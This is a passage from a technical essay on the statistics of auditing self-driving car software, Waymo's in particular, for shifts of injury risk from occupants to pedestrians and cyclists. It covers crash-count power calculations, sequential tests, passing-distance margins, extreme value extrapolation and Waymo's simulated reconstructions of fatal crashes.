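When the increase is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of crashes needed to detect it. A larger fleet would shorten the wait but would not change the last column. By the time crash counts can reliably reveal a 10% increase, about 165 injury crashes have happened that the old version would have avoided.

A safer fleet is harder to audit this way because it has fewer crashes. If Waymo's cars injured pedestrians at the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, they would reach 1,650 crashes in 4.8 billion miles instead of 64 billion. But the shift would also do less harm in a safer fleet. A 10% increase in Waymo's present rate would add one injury crash with a pedestrian per 390 million miles, or about one every two years for the current fleet. A regulator might reasonably tolerate that uncertainty for now, but in a fleet a hundred times larger, the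 same increase would add about 50 crashes a year.

If we counted all injury crashes, we would need only about 2.5 billion miles, or 12 years, to detect a 10% increase. But that total combines injuries to users and bystanders, so it could hide a shift in risk from users to bystanders.

### Human drivers as a fixed benchmark

Comparing a fleet with human drivers takes fewer miles, because people have driven so far that their crash rate has almost no random error. Only the fleet's count is uncertain. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard error of about one half whatever the average, so the number of crashes expected at the human rate must be

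*E* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × (√*r* − 1)²)

For an excess of 10% over the human rate, *E* is about 820. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have that many injury crashes with pedestrians in 2.4 billion miles, which Waymo's fleet would cover in about 12 years.

This is much more achievable, but it would miss most learned shifts. Waymo's rate for pedestrians would have to rise about fifteenfold to exceed the human rate by 10%, so a careless update could multiply the danger several times over and still pass. The calculation also treats the benchmark as exact. An error of 10% in the adjustment for unreported crashes would be as large as the effect, and more driving would not remove that error.

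The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016). It estimates how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they were safer than human drivers, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. A fleet with no deaths would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than this. A fleet whose true rate was 20% lower than the human one would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the rate was only 5% lower, an 80% chance would require 215 billion miles.

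Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods as well. These figures were a best case because Kalra and Paddock treated the rate for human drivers as known and unchanging.

Autonomous vehicles now drive far more than they did then. Google's test fleet, which became Waymo, drove 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, and Waymo now covers that distance in less than three days. Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles. Waymo has passed that distance, and its reduction in injury crashes is 82%, which takes far fewer miles to establish. Waymo still has too few miles to report a separate comparison for deaths. But Kalra and Paddock also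 warned that as the vehicles improved, verifying changes in their performance would take many millions of miles. The number of miles needed to detect small changes in harm to one group of bystanders is as discouraging as it was in 2016.

### Testing for the shift itself

The measure S reflects both the fall in users' risk and the rise in bystanders' risk, but its variance is the sum of the reciprocals of four counts, one each for users and bystanders under the old and new versions. If any of these counts is small, S is imprecise.

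With the invented policies A and B, S was easier to establish than the increase in bystanders' risk, because users were injured as often as bystanders and users' risk fell by 20%. For Waymo, S would be harder to establish than the increase, because the Waymo's own airbags deploy in so few crashes. Over 263 million miles in four cities, airbags deployed in the Waymo in 13 crashes and only in other vehicles in 65. If an update lowered the first rate by 10% and raised the second by 10%, detecting the increase alone would take about 6.7 billion miles per version, and detecting that S was above zero would take 9.8 billion.

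To establish the shift, the auditor would also have to show that users' risk had fallen, which would take about 30 billion miles. In a fleet that protects its users this well, the benefit to them may be harder to prove than the harm to bystanders. An auditor who cares mainly about the harm should probably test for it directly and treat the benefit to users as a separate question.

### Updates restart the count

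A software version used for three months would cover about 52 million miles at Waymo's present pace. It would have 1.3 injury crashes with pedestrians on average, and even a fivefold increase under the next version would probably go unnoticed.

In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and three colleagues, all at Waymo, acknowledge that a version may never drive far enough for a rigorous analysis. They add that it is unclear how large a modification must be to count as a new version. If the auditor restarts the count after every small correction, no version will ever have enough miles, but restarting it only after major releases will average away any shift that a small correction introduces.

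The service may also move to busier streets at the same time, and the resulting rise in crashes can look like worse software. Scanlon and colleagues cite research on the first driverless operations in San Francisco, where the cars began in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, human drivers' crash rate in the areas where the cars operated was over 30% above that average.

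### Many groups and repeated looks

A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm in one in 20 tests when nothing has changed. An auditor who tests many groups will therefore find some apparent shifts by chance.

The IIHS estimate for cyclists may be a false alarm. If Waymo's cars had reduced every kind of crash by the same 68%, they would have had 0.8 crashes with cyclists on average, and the chance of three or more would have been about 5%. On its own, that would be fairly good evidence that cyclists were doing worse than everyone else, but it is weaker because cyclists had the highest rate ratio of the ten main types of crash that Teoh and colleagues reported. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

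The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With ten groups, each result must reach the 0.5% level, or 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.96. To keep 80% power, the auditor needs 70% more crashes, which raises the mileage needed for the pedestrian estimate from 64 billion miles to about 108 billion. The auditor could avoid most of this increase by naming one or two groups in advance, such as cyclists if the update changes how the car overtakes, and treating any other finding as a lead to check with new data.

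The earlier finding that cars with automatic braking were hit from behind 20% more often may also have been a false alarm. Scanlon and colleagues mention a newer, larger analysis by PARTS, a partnership between the American government and carmakers. That analysis had each vehicle's mileage and found that cars with automatic braking were hit from behind at a similar or slightly lower rate. The braking systems may have improved since the earlier study, so the newer result doesn't prove that the original one was due to chance.

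Testing the same comparison repeatedly causes a similar problem. Waymo updates its figures every few months, and an auditor might test for harm to cyclists at each release. If the risk to cyclists hasn't changed, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19% after ten evenly spaced tests and 25% after 20. An auditor who stops at the first significant result will therefore report too many shifts. A company, by contrast, is tempted to wait for a favourable result and publish then.

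Scanlon and colleagues warn that this danger grows as data accumulate, because more data can be divided in more ways. They recommend that companies and evaluators publish their benchmarks, the outcomes they will study and a power analysis before the miles build up. They also recommend choosing the period of analysis before looking at the results. This would restrain both sides, provided someone outside the company checks that it followed its plan.

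### Monitoring without waiting for the end

An auditor cannot responsibly wait 15 years for the planned sample before checking a fleet. Sequential methods allow repeated checks by setting a stricter threshold for each one. With ten checks, a threshold of about 2.56 standard errors at each check keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. But if no alarm comes early, the study needs up to about 30% more crashes to keep the same power.

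Another method, the sequential probability ratio test, updates a running score after every crash. To test whether the rate has risen by a factor *r*, the auditor calculates

score = (crashes so far × ln *r*) − (crashes expected at the old rate × (*r* − 1))

The auditor raises an alarm if the score reaches 2.77 and stops with no alarm if it falls to −1.56. These limits correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real increase of the suspected size. For a suspected doubling, each crash adds 0.69 to the score, and each crash expected at the old rate subtracts 1. Eight crashes in a period when 2.7 were expected would trigger an alarm.

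The test needs less driving because a clear result can end it early. If the rate had risen by 10%, it would stop after about 390 expected crashes on average, compared with about 650 for a single test at the end with the same error rates. For pedestrians, even the shorter test would take 15 billion miles. Both crash counts assume that the auditor already knows the old rate exactly, but seven observed crashes are compatible with a true average anywhere from 2.8 to 14.4. If the true average were twice the observed one, a test for a doubling would probably raise an alarm even if the software had not changed.

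Sequential monitoring is therefore useful for catching a disaster quickly but not for finding a shift of a few per cent. It also needs prompt and consistent data. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

### Pooling cities and versions

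Combining data from several cities provides more crashes to analyze, but the software's effect on bystanders may differ between cities. A change to overtaking might matter in a city with narrow cycle lanes and make no difference in one where few people cycle.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the same problem in insurance. It compared several measures of how similar cities are, for use in predicting one city's claims from claims in others. With four cities, no measure clearly predicted best. Simulations indicated that more claims from the same four cities would not reliably show which was best, because the main source of noise was which cities happened to be in the sample. With 40 claims per city, it would take about 12 cities to have an 80% chance of telling apart a similarity measure learned from data and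 a simpler one based on distance.

The same limit applies to an auditor who wants to know what an update does in cities generally. Suppose the update raises bystanders' risk by 10% on average, but the effect varies between cities with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With five cities, the smallest average increase the auditor could reliably detect would be about 13%, even with unlimited crash data from each. Nine cities would in principle be enough to detect the 10% increase. An auditor who only wants the total harm in the five cities does not face this limit, but could still miss an increase in one city if risk fell in the others.

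Pooling versions can hide the change. If the newest version raises bystanders' risk by 10% and the auditor combines it with three earlier versions that each drove the same distance, the average increase is 2.5%. The auditor has four times as much data but needs about 15 times as many crashes to detect the increase.

As compromises, Scanlon and colleagues describe a rolling window, which covers only the most recent miles, and a weighted total, which keeps all the miles but gives recent ones more influence. Both respond to changes faster than an all-time total but leave the auditor with less effective data. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation*, a 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, points out that the usual Poisson calculation assumes a constant rate, which a software update may change. A model can let the rate vary over time instead, but the answer then depends partly on how the analyst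 assumes the rate varies.

Bayesian methods, which combine new data with earlier beliefs, make that dependence explicit. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, describes how researchers reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem. They asked how much crash-free driving should raise people's existing confidence in a car, and later extended the method to cars that had changed. They found that strong claims were still hard to prove and that the result depended heavily on the initial confidence.

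Suppose a new version of Waymo's software had two injury crashes with pedestrians in its first 52 million miles. Based on those miles alone, its estimated crash rate would be 49% above the old version's. If the auditor also counted the old version's miles and crashes at full weight, the estimate would be 8% above the old rate. At a tenth of that weight, it would be 32% above. The auditor cannot determine the right weight from the crashes, because it depends on how much the update changed.

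Pooling helps most when small shifts build up in the same direction. Detecting a single 2% increase takes about 39,600 crashes, but after ten such updates, comparing the last version with the original takes only about 360. An auditor should therefore compare each version with a fixed early version as well as with the one before it. Observing even 360 injury crashes with pedestrians would take about 14 billion miles of driving.

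### The curse of rarity

The same scarcity affects how the software learns. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes how dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain little information about them.

During training, a program estimates from a sample of driving which change in its settings would improve its score. In Liu and Feng's model, ordinary driving contributes nothing to this estimate on average but still adds noise. If one moment in a million is informative, the variance of an estimate from all the driving is at least a million times that of an estimate from the informative moments alone, though the exact factor depends on the simplifying assumption that the noise is as large in rare moments as in ordinary ones. An audit misses a small learned shift because too few events reveal it, and this argument suggests that the shift could survive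 training for the same reason.

Liu and Feng propose training on the rare events. They add that the training must include near misses, in which the car avoided a crash, because crashes alone would not be enough. When they wrote, they considered automated vehicles significantly less safe than human drivers. That is no longer true of Waymo's vehicles, but informative events are still scarce.

One response is to make dangerous events more common in simulation. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this with importance sampling in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. If the simulator makes a dangerous manoeuvre by another driver 1,000 times as likely as on real roads, a crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate stays correct if the simulated traffic is realistic, and the test needs far fewer miles. They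 estimated that Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, some 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Even considerable errors in the simulated traffic would not hide a difference that large, but they might hide a 10% difference in harm to cyclists.

Another response is to count milder events on real roads. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that 6.1 million miles with a trained operator on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of low-severity collisions, and that Waymo used those rates to track its progress. The same reasoning applies to events without contact. If a car passed dangerously close to a pedestrian 100 times for every injury crash, detecting a 10% increase in close passes would take 640 million miles, about three years of driving at Waymo's present pace, instead of 64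 billion. The auditor would then have to show that more close passes lead to more injuries.

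## Position in the lane: measuring safety margins instead of crashes

A self-driving car may shift risk from its occupants onto cyclists by driving only a few centimetres further from lorries and closer to cyclists. Suppose a car 2 metres wide passes between a lorry and a cyclist who are 4.5 metres apart, with 2.5 metres of total clearance. If the car passes 1 metre from the lorry, it passes 1.5 metres from the cyclist. Moving 5 centimetres further from the lorry makes the occupants slightly safer, because a collision with a lorry could kill them and a collision with a bicycle almost certainly would not, but it reduces the cyclist's clearance to 1.45 metres.

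Crash counts might take decades to reveal such a shift, but the car's sensors measure both gaps on every pass. These gaps are safety margins, continuous measures of how close a manoeuvre came to causing harm. An auditor can collect thousands of them in ordinary traffic.

The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone, which would delay its users instead of putting them at more risk. Even if it does pass, the reduction in one side's risk need not equal the increase in the other's. In the simulations in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, a planner that weighed everyone's risk, not only the car's, reduced other road users' risk score by 8 to 22% and raised the car's by 7 to 9%.

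### Where engineers and the public would put the car

*Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013), a Google patent, describes one way for a car to choose its position in the lane. The car identifies the objects around it and estimates when it will be alongside each one. It then sets a desired gap for each object, weights the gaps and looks for the safest path if it cannot keep them all. Lorries get more room than small cars because they tend to wobble. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also get a large gap because hitting them has worse consequences. The car may treat the gap to a pedestrian as a strict limit and the gap to a guard rail or a small car as one it can break.

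A self-driving car between a lorry and a small car moves towards the small car. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) expects that over millions of miles, moving over in this way would lead to slightly more crashes for drivers of small cars than for lorry drivers. This moves risk "from one party to another, without anyone's consent". Between a lorry and a cyclist, the car needs a large gap on both sides, so its position depends on the weight given to each.

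A car built as the patent describes would contain a list of gaps and weights that an auditor could read, although a patent does not establish how any car actually drives. Goodall also reproduces example figures from a second Google patent, in which the penalty for a possible event is its severity multiplied by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a severity of 100,000, and being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a severity of 20,000. An auditor with the real figures could see directly how a company weighed harm outside the car against harm inside it, but would have to infer a learned policy's weighting from where the car drives. Even a written list could contain a preference that nobody chose, since Dolgov and Urmson suggest basing the gaps on observations of human drivers.

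In the German survey by Krügel and Uhl, members of the public each saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 steps. The middle position had the lowest chance of a collision, and participants were to assume that any collision would kill everyone involved. Krügel and Uhl recruited 4,104 people and kept the 1,807 who answered two control questions correctly.

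Participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, by about two steps for each additional person. They chose much the same position whether the car was empty or they imagined themselves inside it. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it, but the difference was not statistically significant. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reports a later experiment with almost 11,000 people in eight countries. Preferences were very similar across the countries, and in none did cyclists get an advantage beyond what their greater vulnerability would explain.

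In the German survey, the occupant was safest in the middle, but an occupant between a lorry and a cyclist is safer closer to the cyclist. The participants never had to decide whether to take room from a cyclist to protect themselves, so a regulator cannot infer from their answers whether the public would accept that.

### How many passes an auditor needs

Passing distance varies from one pass to the next with the street, the traffic and the cyclist. Suppose its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 30 centimetres. This figure is only illustrative. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-centimetre change in the average at the usual 5% level, the auditor needs this many passes under each version of the software:

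*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30/5)² ≈ 565

If the fleet passes between a lorry and a cyclist once every 1,000 miles, it must drive 565,000 miles to make 565 passes. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about a day, but it would need centuries to detect a 10% increase in injury crashes with pedestrians. Detecting even a 1-centimetre change would take only about 14,000 passes.

These numbers hold only if the passes are independent, but passes on the same street tend to be alike. Suppose each street supplies 50 passes and a tenth of the variance comes from differences between streets. If the two versions drove on different streets, the auditor would need about six times as many passes, or 3,300 per version, which is still very little driving.

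The danger comes mainly from the closest passes, however. If passing distances follow a normal distribution with an average of 150 centimetres, and 2.3% of passes are closer than 90 centimetres, reducing the average to 145 raises that share to 3.3%, an increase of almost half. An auditor who counted only these close passes would need about 3,800 passes per version instead of 565, but the count would be more closely related to collisions than the average distance is.

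Measurement errors matter more than the number of passes. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) warn in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that a system can score well on standard detection tests and still lose track of road users when they come close together and negotiate who goes first, which is when an auditor most needs the data. An update may also change how the car measures distance. If the new version includes the handlebars in a cyclist's outline and the old one did not, the recorded gap will shrink even though the car drives exactly as before. The auditor should therefore measure the raw sensor recordings from both versions with the same separate program.

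### Choosing the right margin

Passing distance is the smallest sideways gap between the car and another road user while they are side by side. Researchers more often use two measures of time, each suited to a different kind of encounter.

Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. For a car directly behind a cyclist, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed, so a car 20 metres behind and 5 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 4 seconds. This simple version assumes both move along one line. A better version predicts the area each will occupy and finds when the two areas first overlap. Salah and colleagues report that the two versions can differ by roughly 20% even in critical situations, when less than 1.5 seconds remain.

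Neither version would reveal the shift in the lane example. A car and a cyclist on straight, parallel paths never collide, so their time to collision is infinite whether the gap between them is 150 centimetres or 15.

Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a car crosses a spot 1.5 seconds after a pedestrian has left it, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds. The value is known only after the event, so it cannot trigger a warning, but it is still suitable for studying logs. It would be a good way to check the complaint that Waymo's cars start accelerating as soon as a pedestrian has walked past.

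Researchers usually call an encounter a conflict if its margin falls below some threshold. *How Much Is Too Much?* (Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) reports thresholds from about 1.5 to 4 seconds for time to collision and from 0 to 6 seconds for post-encroachment time. Besides changing the number of conflicts, a different threshold could change which of two versions of a car's software looks worse, just as it changed which drivers looked worst in studies of harsh braking. The auditor should fix the threshold before seeing the data, or compare the whole distribution of margins.

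### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

A regulator will want to know how many injuries a smaller margin causes. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of rare floods, offers a way to estimate the number of crashes from near misses alone. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, use a common form of it, which works as follows:

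1. Find the shortest time to collision in each encounter. A value of zero is a crash.
2. Choose a threshold *c*, such as 1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters below it.
3. Calculate how far below the threshold each of these encounters went.
4. Fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to those amounts. It has a scale *β*, which describes how far below the threshold encounters typically go, and a shape *ξ*, which describes how quickly the more extreme ones die out.
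5. Extend the curve to zero seconds. The probability that a conflict becomes a crash is (1 + *ξc*/*β*)^(−1/*ξ*).
6. Multiply by the number of conflicts expected in a year.

The fifth step is the risky one, because it relies on a part of the curve where there may be no data. The table shows the result for a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a scale of 0.3 seconds and four possible shapes.

| Shape *ξ* | Estimated share of conflicts that become crashes |
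|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 150 |
| −0.10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| −0.15 | 1 in 10,000 |
| −0.20 | None |

With 500 conflicts, the 95% confidence interval for the shape parameter would extend about 0.08 on either side of the estimate, enough to include most of the shape values in this table.

An auditor can compare two versions more reliably than estimate the crash probability of either, because part of the error cancels. Suppose an update increases the scale by 5%, so that conflicts go slightly closer to zero. The estimated number of crashes per conflict rises by 27% if the shape is 0 and by 59% if it is −0.10. These results are much closer together than the two estimates of the crash probability itself, which differ by a factor of seven. But the error cancels only if both versions have the same shape, and they may not if the update changes how the policy reacts in emergencies.

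Liu, Prato and Markkula tested the method on five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. At each junction, they simulated an hour of traffic five times with drivers that followed simple rules and five times with drivers whose behaviour a machine learning model had learned from real traffic. They then compared the predictions with police-reported crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023. Predictions based on conflicts between the learned drivers were in line with the real crashes. The rule-based drivers gave no meaningful prediction, and neither did counting the learned drivers' simulated crashes directly.

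This is encouraging, but real crash counts at single junctions are a weak test. A junction with three crashes in three years, for example, has a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.9 crashes a year, so predictions that differ by a factor of ten could all fall within it. The study also left out pedestrians and cyclists.

One result for pedestrians is much less encouraging. For *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections*, Anowar, Haque and colleagues (2025) filmed nine junctions in Dhaka for two hours each and found about 141,000 encounters with a post-encroachment time below 5 seconds. They used another form of the theory, block maxima, which divides time into blocks, here traffic-light cycles, and fits a curve to the most extreme value in each block. The usual formula predicted 388,392 crashes, whereas police had recorded 36 daytime crashes with pedestrians at these junctions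 over five years.

Unreported crashes cannot explain an error of more than 10,000 times. Anowar and colleagues attribute the error to the habits of pedestrians in Dhaka, who routinely cross through very small gaps in traffic, so a short post-encroachment time there does not mean that anything went wrong. They correct for this by counting only the crash risk above a threshold, which is the average risk per cycle plus a multiple of its standard deviation. With this correction, the average predictions of their models ranged from 0 to 698.

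The correction would be a serious mistake in an audit. If a new version of a car's software raised the risk in every cycle by the same amount, the average would rise by that amount too, and subtracting it would remove the whole shift. An auditor who used this method would have to subtract the old version's average from both versions.

Automated vehicles record the necessary data. According to Salah and colleagues, Anis and colleagues used recordings from these vehicles to estimate short-term crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. But given the errors in Dhaka, a regulator should not treat such an estimate as a number of injuries until someone has checked it against real crashes of the same type.

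### Before and after an update

The simplest way for an auditor to use a fleet's logs is to compare passes before and after a software update. This is a natural experiment, in which an event that happened for other reasons divides the data into two groups. The comparison is valid only if nothing else affecting passing distance changed at the same time. But the weather may have improved and brought out less experienced cyclists, or the service may have expanded to narrower streets.

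Comparing the same streets at the same hours removes some of these differences. A gradual release removes more, because the auditor can use cars without the update to measure how other changes affected the gap. Suppose the average gap falls from 150 to 143 centimetres in the updated cars and from 150 to 148 in the others over the same weeks. The update then accounts for 5 of the 7 centimetres. This works best if the company chooses at random which cars to update first. If it starts with the cars in its easiest district, the gap might have changed differently in the two groups even without the update.

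An update can also change which cyclists the car overtakes, and this is harder to account for. Suppose the old version meets 200 cyclists, overtakes 100 of them at an average distance of 150 centimetres, and waits behind the rest. The new version overtakes the same 100 at the same distance, and another 25 at an average of 125 centimetres. The overall average falls to 145 centimetres, even though the original 100 cyclists have as much room as before. The 25 additional passes may still be a risk shift, but they happen because the car waits less often, not because its lane position has changed. To distinguish these two causes, the auditor has to count every encounter with a cyclist, including those in which the car waited.

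For each encounter, the auditor needs the software version, the time and place, the speeds, what was on each side of the car, and the gap on each side. If the gaps to the cyclist and the lorry both shrink, the car has probably moved to narrower streets. If the cyclist's gap shrinks and the lorry's grows, the car has changed how it divides the space. In the opening example, the cyclist's share of the free space falls from 60% to 58%. Using this share as the measure would remove much of the variation between wide and narrow streets.

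A comparison between versions can detect only changes. If the first version already passed cyclists too closely and every later version left the same gap, every comparison would show zero difference.

### With and without a passenger

Robotaxis often travel empty, which distorts their injury counts but gives an auditor a second natural experiment. A policy that reduces a cyclist's margin to protect the people inside the car may stop doing so when the car is empty. The auditor would compare how the car divides the space on occupied and empty trips, using the same software version for both so that updates don't affect the comparison.

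This assumes that the two kinds of trip are otherwise alike, but they often differ in route and time of day. The best comparison is probably between the last few minutes before a pick-up and the first few minutes after it, in the same neighbourhood and traffic. Even then, the software may steer more gently for comfort when a rider is on board, which could change the gaps even if it doesn't favour the rider's safety. The auditor also needs a record of whether anyone was in the car on each pass, preferably from the seat or seat belt sensors, because a car on its way to a pick-up may have a member of staff inside.

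The auditor also needs to know whether the policy receives any information about passengers. If it does not, it will drive the same way with and without them, however strongly it favours users, and may have learned to drive as if someone were always inside. Finding no difference between occupied and empty cars is therefore weak evidence that there is no shift, but a clear difference on matched streets would be strong evidence that the policy responds to having people on board. If the policy does receive the information, the auditor can ask the company to change only that input in a simulator and see whether the car's position in the lane changes.

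### Whether a closer pass is a more dangerous one

Both comparisons can show that a car leaves cyclists less room, but not that it injures more of them, because a car that reacts faster needs less room. If a cyclist drifts towards the car at half a metre per second, a car that responds a tenth of a second sooner has 5 centimetres more room left when it starts to move away. By this measure, it could pass 5 centimetres closer than its predecessor at the same risk. Kalantari and colleagues cite a similar result for cars following one another, where a crash remains unlikely as long as the following driver's time gap is at least as long as their reaction time.

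A car that steers more precisely can pass closer on average but make fewer very close passes. If an update lowers the average distance from 150 to 145 centimetres but cuts the standard deviation from 30 to 25, the share of passes closer than 90 centimetres falls from 2.3% to 1.4%. An auditor who looked only at the average would report harm where there is probably a benefit. A narrow gap is also less dangerous at 15 mph than at 40.

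These are reasons to measure more than the average distance. If a company tells the auditor that its new version passes closer because it reacts faster, it should be able to demonstrate the faster reaction on a test track and explain why the cyclist should get none of the benefit. Reacting a tenth of a second sooner makes the cyclist safer if the car keeps its old distance, but if the car uses the whole improvement to move away from the lorry, only the occupants are safer, and the benefit is unequal at best.

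The cyclist does not know how quickly the car reacts, so a close pass may frighten them into swerving towards the kerb or into a parked car's opening door. The car's reaction time will not prevent that. If they fall without touching the car, a comparison like Waymo's would leave the crash out. Repeated close passes could also persuade some people to stop cycling, which would lower the number of injuries without making cycling safer.

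The same logs contain some evidence about this, because the car's sensors track the cyclist during the pass and for a few seconds afterwards. An auditor can check whether, after an update, more cyclists brake, wobble or move towards the kerb as the car draws level. These reactions are far more common than injuries, so a few thousand passes might be enough to detect a change. If cyclists react more often to the new version on the same streets and at the same speeds, the car's faster reaction does not cancel the harm.

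## Re-running crashes in simulation: Waymo's reconstructions and what they could reveal

Driving logs never contain exactly the same encounter twice, but an auditor can repeat an encounter in a simulator and change one thing. Volvo and Uber used this method, called counterfactual simulation, to study the Tempe crash. Waymo has used it to estimate what its cars would have done in dozens of other people's fatal crashes.

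### Fatal crashes in Chandler

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) starts with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. All six researchers worked at Waymo, which was already running driverless taxis there. They obtained police reports, photographs and other records for 92 of the crashes and dropped one because the road had since changed. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the other 91 without knowing who would use the results or why.

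The team then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's February 2021 software. The initiator was the road user who first did something unexpected, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, and the responder was the one who had to react. The software could not replace pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or lorry drivers. The team also left out crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph and in places without a suitable Waymo map. That left 72 crashes, which produced 91 simulations because the software could take either role in some of them.

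Waymo's software keeps to the speed limit, so a simulated car that replaced a speeding driver might reach the junction a second late and miss the collision by luck. The team therefore chose starting points from which the two road users would still have collided if neither had reacted. The car started too far away to detect the other road user, who then followed a fixed path without braking or swerving to avoid the car. The team ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

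| Simulations | Total | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software as initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Software as responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| Pedestrian crashes, both roles | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist crashes, both roles | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The initiator results mostly confirm that the software obeys traffic rules, because many of the original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lane or turned without leaving enough room. The responder results are a better test of how the software handles other people's mistakes. In 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided as responder, it acted early enough to need no hard braking or sharp steering. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of the car.

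The software was the responder in ten of the pedestrian simulations, and in nine of those the pedestrian was crossing without right of way. It avoided all 20 collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, which is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if these were a random sample of dangerous scenes, the 95% interval for the true failure rate would run from zero to about 17%. The result also cannot show a risk shift, because without any collisions there is no remaining risk to divide between users and bystanders.

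### An attentive human driver as the baseline

Police reported that many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, so doing better than them is a low bar. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) use a higher one in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They first released the study in 2022, so it describes software from that period. It compares Waymo's software with NIEON, a simulated human driver whose name stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". NIEON never looks away, so it is more consistent than any real person.

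NIEON takes over only when a situation requires an emergency manoeuvre, which happened in sixteen of the responder scenes. It starts from the same speed and position as Waymo's car and reacts once enough evidence has built up that another road user is not behaving as expected. Its reaction times come from recordings of real driving. When it brakes, deceleration builds up at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², and it can also swerve.

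| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided, all 16 scenes | 12 | 10 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on scenes (7) | 7 | 7 |
| Other scenes at junctions (9) | 5 | 3 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk from the original crashes | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be chance. The case-by-case results are stronger evidence, because Waymo's software did better in all six scenes where either driver crashed. If the two were equally good, one of them would do better in all six only about 3% of the time. Scanlon and colleagues mainly attribute the result to the software reacting earlier. NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact in three of its six collisions.

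In one of those six, NIEON's collision was slightly worse than the original. The human driver had been driving just below the speed limit, whereas NIEON was given the speed of Waymo's car, which was at the limit. The comparison tests how well a car responds to danger, but not whether it should have been going more slowly beforehand.

This limitation came up again after a real crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's model. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman objected that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and never needed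 a panic stop.

A rough calculation supports Koopman's point. With equally hard braking, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about the same distance as stopping from 16 mph. If the car had been going 15 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance, it would probably have stopped before reaching her. Software can therefore react faster than any human and still put a child at more risk than a slower driver would. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one.

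Waymo's newer model may be able to test such choices. ReD (Reference Driver), which Waymo (2026) introduced in June 2026, can anticipate a hazard and slow down before a conflict begins. It is also fully automated, whereas NIEON needs people to mark when the danger in each scene becomes apparent. Waymo released the research code under a non-commercial licence.

The model behind ReD comes from *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025). It repeatedly predicts what other road users might do and chooses the actions it predicts will lead to the fewest unwelcome surprises. The researchers compared it with human drivers in three situations: a vehicle ahead brakes, an oncoming vehicle crosses into the lane, and a vehicle pulls out at a junction without giving way. They adjusted the model by hand to match people in the first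 two and kept the same settings for the third. None of the three involved a pedestrian or a cyclist, so the model still needs testing against human drivers in encounters with them.

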